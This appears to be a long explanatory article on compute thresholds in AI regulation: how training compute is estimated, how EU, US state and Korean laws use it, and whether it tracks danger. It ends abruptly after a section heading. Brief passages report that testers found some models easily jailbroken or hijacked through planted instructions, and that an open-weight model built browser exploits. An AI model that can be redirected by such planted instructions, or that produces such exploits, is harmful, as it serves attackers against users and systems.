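# Compute and data thresholds in AI regulation, and the problem of systems built from many models

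## What the thresholds are and how training compute is counted

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off, expressed as a number of arithmetic operations, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model has duties that other developers do not. The European Union, South Korea and California have such thresholds in force, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The laws aim mostly at rare and severe harm, such as a cyberattack that software carries out without human supervision, or expert help in building a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that kind of danger before a model exists, so legislators rely on a proxy, usually the amount of computation used to make the model.

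Nearly all the models at issue are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The continuation depends on billions of adjustable numbers in the program, called parameters (statutes also use the term weights). Training sets these numbers. The computer works through an enormous body of text, predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After this main run, developers usually train the model further, either on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success (reinforcement learning).

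A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed, and even careful writers confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the think tank CSIS, describes the legal thresholds as operations per second, as does the law firm ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, but the thresholds are totals. A vetoed California bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used both quantities. It defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and it set its threshold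 for models at 10^26 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that total.

People rarely use a model on its own. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result, until the task is finished. The scaffold is the ordinary software that calls the model, carries out its actions, passes text along, and supplies tools and memory. A composed system is an AI system made of several models, or several copies of one model, joined by such software. A small example is three models that each answer a medical question, plus a few lines of code that return the majority answer. Each model has its own training compute, but the system as a whole never had a training run, so it has no obvious figure. This makes it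 awkward to apply a law whose coverage depends on training compute.

### Why draw a line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and the accessible parts of a children's product may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. A bank does not suddenly become dangerous when its assets grow from $249 billion to $250 billion, and the danger that an AI company's risk assessment is meant to address presumably also comes in degrees. But the company either has to publish the assessment or it doesn't, so the rule needs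 a fixed point at which the duty begins.

Wherever a compute threshold is first set, it will produce both false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a model above the threshold that poses little danger, so its developer does unnecessary paperwork. A false negative is a dangerous model below the threshold that escapes the rules. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. How bad this tradeoff is depends on how closely training compute tracks danger. If danger always rose with compute, a correctly placed threshold would avoid both errors, but no placement would help if the two were unrelated.

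Compute appeals to legislators partly for administrative reasons. Bommasani and colleagues point out that quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for it, while test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users only after release. A duty concerning how a company trains a model is hard to impose if the company learns only a year after training ended that the duty applies. There are also fairly authoritative methods for measuring training compute, and the core of the usual one can be written in one line.

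### The 6ND estimate

Training a language model costs roughly six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) popularised the approximation.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To predict a token, the computer passes numbers forward through the model. Nearly every parameter is used once to multiply an incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backward from the error. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, which it needs to adjust the parameter, and how the error would change if the incoming number changed,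 which it needs to carry the correction back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds 4 operations, for a total of 6.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the figures Meta published for its Llama 3 70B, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP to train. That is below the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 that South Korea and the three American states use, but above 10^23, where basic European duties begin. The EU would require the developer to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy, with partial exemptions if it released the model under a free and open licence. The developer would have no duties under the other thresholds.

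Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. EU law presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, and imposes heavier duties as a result. The model is still below the American and Korean thresholds. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

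The third case needs more care over what counts as N. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Each token is processed using only its active parameters, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, about half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters in total. This estimate crosses only the threshold for the basic European tier. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, wrongly placing the model well over the higher European threshold.

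The formula is an approximation that omits the computation relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. For a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 8,000 tokens at a time, this adds several percent to the total. This error hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it would matter to a developer whose estimate was 9.7 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold.

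One can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run and the operations each chip actually completes per second. Sixteen thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, would need about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This method doesn't require N or D, so a data centre operator could use it without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues list this possibility of outside verification among the strengths of compute as a measure.

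### What goes into the total

Neither method settles which operations to count, which depends on the wording of the statute. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives the fullest American definition. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", so whole-number arithmetic is included, and it does not distinguish between high-precision operations and the less demanding low-precision ones that modern chips are optimised for. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither of which would cross the 10^26 threshold alone, therefore crosses it with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

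6ND also becomes less reliable for reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and some of them are then used to adjust the parameters. The most natural reading of SB 53 counts the compute for both the attempts and the adjustments, since both are part of reinforcement learning.

The compute used to make synthetic data is harder to account for. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, which is called distillation when the aim is to transfer a stronger model's abilities to the new one. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The definition in SB 53 does not specify whether that compute counts toward the new model's total, or whether failed runs and preliminary experiments do. Bommasani and colleagues mention distillation and large-scale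 synthetic data as reasons the accounting has become complex.

The enacted thresholds are all based on training compute, so they do not count the ordinary use of a finished model. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to produce a thousand-token answer. By the same arithmetic, any model's inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For this model that means 45 trillion tokens, which a widely used service can reach.

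### The rules and their numbers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets the lowest enacted compute threshold for heavy duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it classifies such a model as one with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider may try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, test results and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users.

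The US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they secured them and what safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to CSIS, its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and also served as a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time and settled on 10^25. There is little sign that anyone worked out the number independently. The sixteen paragraphs of legislative findings that open SB 53 contain no explanation of why the threshold should be 10^26.

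SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In ordinary speech a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, so a model can be frontier in one sense and not the other. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has begun training one with the intention of using that much compute, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments for each model, and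 send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. A start-up with no revenue would have the lighter duties as soon as it began a large enough training run, although CSIS describes SB 53 as reaching only companies above the revenue threshold.

New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and forbids a large frontier developer to operate in the state without a disclosure statement on file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one, after negotiation with the legislature, on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial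 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The state thresholds mostly trigger disclosure requirements. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a government to approve its model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Mandated transparency also makes the exact threshold somewhat less important, since a company whose model is covered unnecessarily has to produce documents and perhaps undergo an audit,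 but does not lose the model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. Both took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes duties to identify, assess and mitigate risk for systems with training compute exceeding 10^26 FLOP that also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that a system must meet all the criteria, so compute alone is not enough. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says "at least" 10^26 rather than "exceeding", but the difference is negligible in practice. The grace period of at least a year matters more, because the ministry in charge will generally defer investigations and fines during it.

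SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer using average cloud prices at the start of training. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the figures were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Because a model had to meet both tests, the cost test could only narrow the law, and it would have narrowed it more as computing got cheaper. For example, a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million and meets the cost test. At $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and does not. The compute needed for coverage would then have risen to 1.44 × 10^26 operations without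 any change to the law's text. The first version of New York's act had the same $100 million test. The final version replaced it, as SB 53 had, with a test based on the company's revenue, which does not depend on the price of chips.

| Rule and status | Number | Covers | Main duties | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 FLOP, a rebuttable presumption; 10^23 for basic duties | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; basic tier: documentation and copyright policy | European Commission, by delegated act |
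| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Companies developing such models | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
| California, SB 53, in force | 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: risk framework, risk assessments | Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
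| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Frontier developers with models in the state | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement for large developers | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Frontier developers | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | General Assembly, on advice from the state emergency management agency |
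| South Korea, AI Basic Act, in force with most fines deferred | 10^26 FLOP, together with other criteria | Operators of the most advanced AI systems | Risk management and user protection across the system's life | Government, by amending the decree |
| California, SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of covered models | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits | A state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027 |

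The American threshold is ten times the European one. If a developer scales parameters and data together, that corresponds to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The difference still has a large effect on how many models are covered. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, lists three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, GPT-4.5 from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are best read as minimums, because Epoch can include only models whose compute it can estimate, and leading developers now seldom publish the parameter and token counts that would make this easy.

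Thresholds like these become outdated, and the laws differ considerably in how quickly they can be updated. The Commission and the Korean government can change theirs through secondary legislation, but in the American states the figure is in the statute itself. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. These criteria are close to those that Bommasani and colleagues set out, and they favour compute, or a very similar measure, over measures that may be more closely related to the danger. New York gives its new office a general power to make rules implementing the act, but this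 presumably does not include changing a definition.

Proposals for international agreements also count training compute in FLOP, but usually to set a ceiling above which no one may train at all. The suggested ceilings run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 2025 draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, would ban training above 10^24. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a ceiling of 10^27. All three of the models worked through above exceed the lower ceiling, the DeepSeek model by a factor of three. The largest of them would need twenty-six times as much training compute to reach the higher one.

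## Does training compute track danger?

The argument for compute thresholds has four premises:

1. More training compute makes a model more capable.
2. More capable models are more dangerous.
3. Dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs.
4. Developers can know a model's training compute early, and outsiders can check it.

The strongest argument for compute thresholds makes only modest claims about how well compute tracks danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, but they still want regulators to use it as an initial filter. A developer that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could start at the threshold, provided the developer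 may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) largely agree and add that the law needs a procedure for updating the threshold.

If the threshold only selects which models to test, false negatives (dangerous models below it) matter much more than false positives (harmless models above it), because the tests will clear the harmless models but the dangerous ones never reach them.

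### Compute and capability

The evidence that compute produces capability comes mainly from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. (Technically, loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.) Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

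L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the other two terms add about 0.17, for a loss of 1.86. Ten times the compute, with N and D each 3.2 times larger, reduces those terms to about 0.12 and the loss to 1.81. The constants would differ with the training data or model design.

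A loss of 1.86 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15.6%. At a loss of 1.81, the probability is about 16.4%. Nobody can tell from that difference whether the larger model can break into a computer network. Pistillo and colleagues point out that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but practical abilities are harder to predict from compute and occasionally jump. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

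Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, its score on whole answers goes from 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden new ability. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the whole answer is often what matters, and this seems right for danger, because an exploit that almost works does no damage. The jumps are a good reason to test large models, since nobody can forecast exactly what those models will be able to do. But they also make any particular compute threshold hard to defend, since a jump could lie just below it.

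In the best-known critique of thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds as enacted were shortsighted. One example was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the 6ND estimate, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10^23, a fifth as much.

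Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribed the existing regulations. They claim only that compute determines capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. The example of Falcon and Llama is compatible with that claim, because the models differ in their data and in how their developers trained them. It is evidence that the relationship between compute and capability shifts over time, but not that there is no relationship. However, a statute applies one number to every developer, year after year, so a relationship that holds only while methods stay the same is much less useful to a legislator than to a researcher planning the next training run.

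Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining, the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1% of the pretraining amount and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That assumption has held up poorly, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as a shift away from scaling pretraining and credits it with the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. xAI announced in 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

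In December 2026, Anthropic published some of the clearest evidence that models can become more capable without better pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so one can compare models with roughly the same pretraining loss to see what else changes. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. CSIS listed GPT-4.5, but not o3, among the three models above 10^26 FLOP. The index scores come from tests run in different configurations, so a gap of three points may mean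 little, but o3's twelve-point lead despite its worse pretraining loss is harder to dismiss.

The timing across the industry fits too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the group's own capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off at roughly that time, but other things also changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the speedup.

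The law has partly dealt with this. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the total, and a recital in the EU's AI Act counts all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, including generating synthetic data. But scaling laws describe the effect of pretraining compute, and nobody has an equally well-tested law for the sum of pretraining and everything after it. Heim and Koessler raised this problem in 2024, and it has since become more serious. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one used for pretraining, or far less, depending on the task and on how much of each the developer has already done. Two models with the same total of 10^26 operations could therefore have quite different abilities. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At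 those rates, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26.

### Capability and danger

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect danger to rise with capability. First, many abilities have both good and bad uses. A model that can find flaws in software, for example, is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Second, people rely more heavily on more capable models, so more is at stake when one fails.

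Both reasons are sound, but danger also depends on who can use a model and what it will refuse to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. US government testers found these models far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to do things it would normally refuse, and to hijacking, where someone plants instructions in material an agent reads to redirect it to their own purposes. An attacker may well find a somewhat weaker model more useful than a stronger one if it complies with harmful requests.

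A model's danger also depends on how its developer releases it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security patches that had not yet reached users. Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on Epoch's index, was more capable. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it.

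A defender of the filter can accept all of this. Even without safeguards, a model that can't do anything dangerous is harmless, so capability sets an upper limit on harm, though it doesn't determine how much harm to expect. A filter needs only the upper limit, and later tests can examine the safeguards. This reply works as long as models with dangerous capabilities stay above the compute threshold. The California Legislature evidently doubted that they would, since it warned in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may call for further legislation.

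### Better algorithms

How long dangerous capability stays above a fixed line depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better designs, data and training methods that produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

If the training compute required falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The last figure is below the American thresholds and the EU's upper one.

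A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is close to the standard estimate for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Pistillo and colleagues use a halving time of nine months, which is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

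More recent estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, groups models into bands of similar capability and estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach each band falls after the first model reaches it. The weighted mean across bands is a fall of about 58-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to drop from 10^26 to 10^25 |
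|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 58-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The two lower rows probably overstate the problem. The analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates. Its author gives the example of o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's band and plausibly used less compute than Grok 3. Including it would have lowered the starting point and slowed the measured fall. Catching up is also faster because later developers have advantages the first one lacked, such as a stronger model to learn from.

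The right-hand side of the table is also doubtful because some innovations may help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many innovations are like this, a rate measured among large models can't be extended to small ones, and an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would not appear in a model trained with 5 × 10^20 three years later. A rate between threefold and sixteenfold seems a reasonable guess for the range that matters to legislators, but nobody has established it.

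The price of using a model is also falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the cost of running models, and cheaper hardware and smaller models both contribute to its fall, so the figure can't go into the formula above. But it affects how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability once some model has it.

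Defenders of thresholds have a good answer to at least part of this. The companies with the largest training runs can also use the better algorithms, and they use them with more compute than anyone else. On this view, new abilities still appear first in the largest runs and reach smaller ones later, and regulators can use the time in between. Pistillo and colleagues hope society will use it to develop safety practices and defences before the abilities spread.

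Our World in Data, using Epoch's figures, reported in December 2026 that the highest training compute estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An ability that first appeared at that scale could be reproduced in a run of 10^26 FLOP after about two years if the compute required falls threefold a year, or after about ten months if it falls sixteenfold. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the intervals are about four years and twenty months. Even ten months would be useful, provided the ability does first appear in a run of that size.

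### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. He warned that a rule based on 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, and said that relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

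This is the most direct evidence against the claim that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs. Models at the frontier of capability were apparently trained with less than a ninth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-6 Astra. At a threefold yearly rate, a factor of nine is two years of algorithmic progress, so the difference between two companies' methods can be as large as the whole interval that regulators were supposed to have. Under SB 53, a new model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, even if the law covers its developer because of a larger model.

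The statement does not identify the models it covers. "Most" could consist largely of small, cheap ones, so the inclusion of some frontier-advancing models matters more. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, while several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. If so, the strongest models may still be above the threshold, and the filter would fail only for models just below them. That would still be a serious failure, but a smaller one than the announcement first suggests.

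How Anthropic counted is also uncertain. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which removes the most obvious doubt. It is still unclear whether the total includes failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Nesov also speculates that one version of Opus learned partly from Mythos, a larger model. If so, the training compute for Opus alone would leave out much of the computation that made it good.

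For a legislator, the disclosure counts more against the 10^26 threshold than against compute as a measure. The European threshold would cover any of these models that used more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic itself has recommended that figure since June 2026, though others dispute the proposal. But the disclosure does suggest that training compute is a poor guide to which of two leading companies has the more capable model.

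### Compute that the total leaves out

Some sources of capability are barely counted in the training compute total. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), worry that four techniques could give a developer a highly capable model without crossing a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises these as fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. All four are ordinary ways to save money, so they matter even when a developer isn't trying to evade the rules.

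Inference compute can substitute for training compute in two main ways. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts at a task while something else picks out a success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed about 87% of the time. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all hundred take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, roughly one part in 45 million of the compute needed to train it on 15 trillion tokens. For someone who wants one difficult task done, repeated attempts take far less compute than training a better model.

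However, the formula overstates how well the method works, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons and so aren't independent. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help. The method also needs an easy way to recognise success. An attacker can test code by running it, but can test a recipe for a pathogen only in a laboratory, where each failure uses up time and materials and may attract attention. So the substitution probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

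Caputo argued early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), that laws about to take effect assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as pretraining showed signs of stalling and companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. Companies did turn to reasoning, but pretraining either didn't stall or didn't stall for long. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only a hundredth as much, 10^24, in one that makes heavy use of inference.

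Defenders can again reply that large models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable system at any given time will still tend to be a large model with a large inference budget. But as with algorithmic progress, a legal threshold stands for a fixed level of ability, and smaller models pass that level as people learn to use them better.

One fix is to test each model with about as much inference compute as a determined user could afford, so that the result reflects what people could get the model to do. This helps only with models above the threshold, where the law requires tests. Another fix is to involve the cloud companies that run models for others. Ansari reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and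 mechanisms that depend on a cloud platform stop working once people run a model on their own hardware.

Reusing existing models causes a different problem, because here the operations left out of the count did go into training something. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters might learn from a trillion tokens of text written by a 405-billion-parameter model. The small model's own training run takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the compute used to write the text brings the total to about 8.6 × 10^23, and adding the larger model's training brings it to about 3.9 × 10^25. Under EU law, the same small model would fall below both thresholds by the first count, cross the threshold for basic duties by the second, and be presumed to pose systemic risk by the third.

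The EU recital on synthetic data points to the middle figure. This is sensible, since the developer knows or can estimate how much text it generated, and it made the text for training. Adding the larger model's training compute would close more of the gap but would produce absurd results, because thousands of hobby projects learn from the outputs of large models and each would inherit the full total. A developer that bought the text from a rival's service also wouldn't know what figure to add. For fine-tuning, as Pistillo and colleagues explain, SB 1047 would have classed a modified version of a covered model as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a new covered model if it took more. Under this rule, the person who modifies a model isn't treated as having trained the original, even though the modified model gets most of its abilities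 from it. The rule works only when the original is itself above the threshold, and it doesn't cover a new model that was merely trained on another model's text.

### Knowing the number early and checking it

Critics have mostly not disputed that compute is easy to know and verify, since developers have to budget for it and data centres can confirm it. Heim and Koessler prefer compute as the initial filter mainly for this reason, though they think it is crude and accept that other measures track danger more closely.

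Reinforcement learning makes it harder to know early whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Developers plan and budget for a single large run, but they may now keep training the same model for months and release several versions along the way. The total compute may cross a threshold long after the first version was released. Heim and Koessler partly foresaw this. One reason they gave for counting only pretraining compute was that developers would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning.

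Outsiders may not have checked a compute figure even when they could. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The public usually learns such things through notes like one that Willison (2025) reproduced in March 2025. It said Anthropic had contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but cut the guess substantially after McCandlish's statement. A regulator with access to data centre records would do better than a forum commenter, but none of the thresholds now in force includes routine checks of those records.

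### Fixed and moving lines

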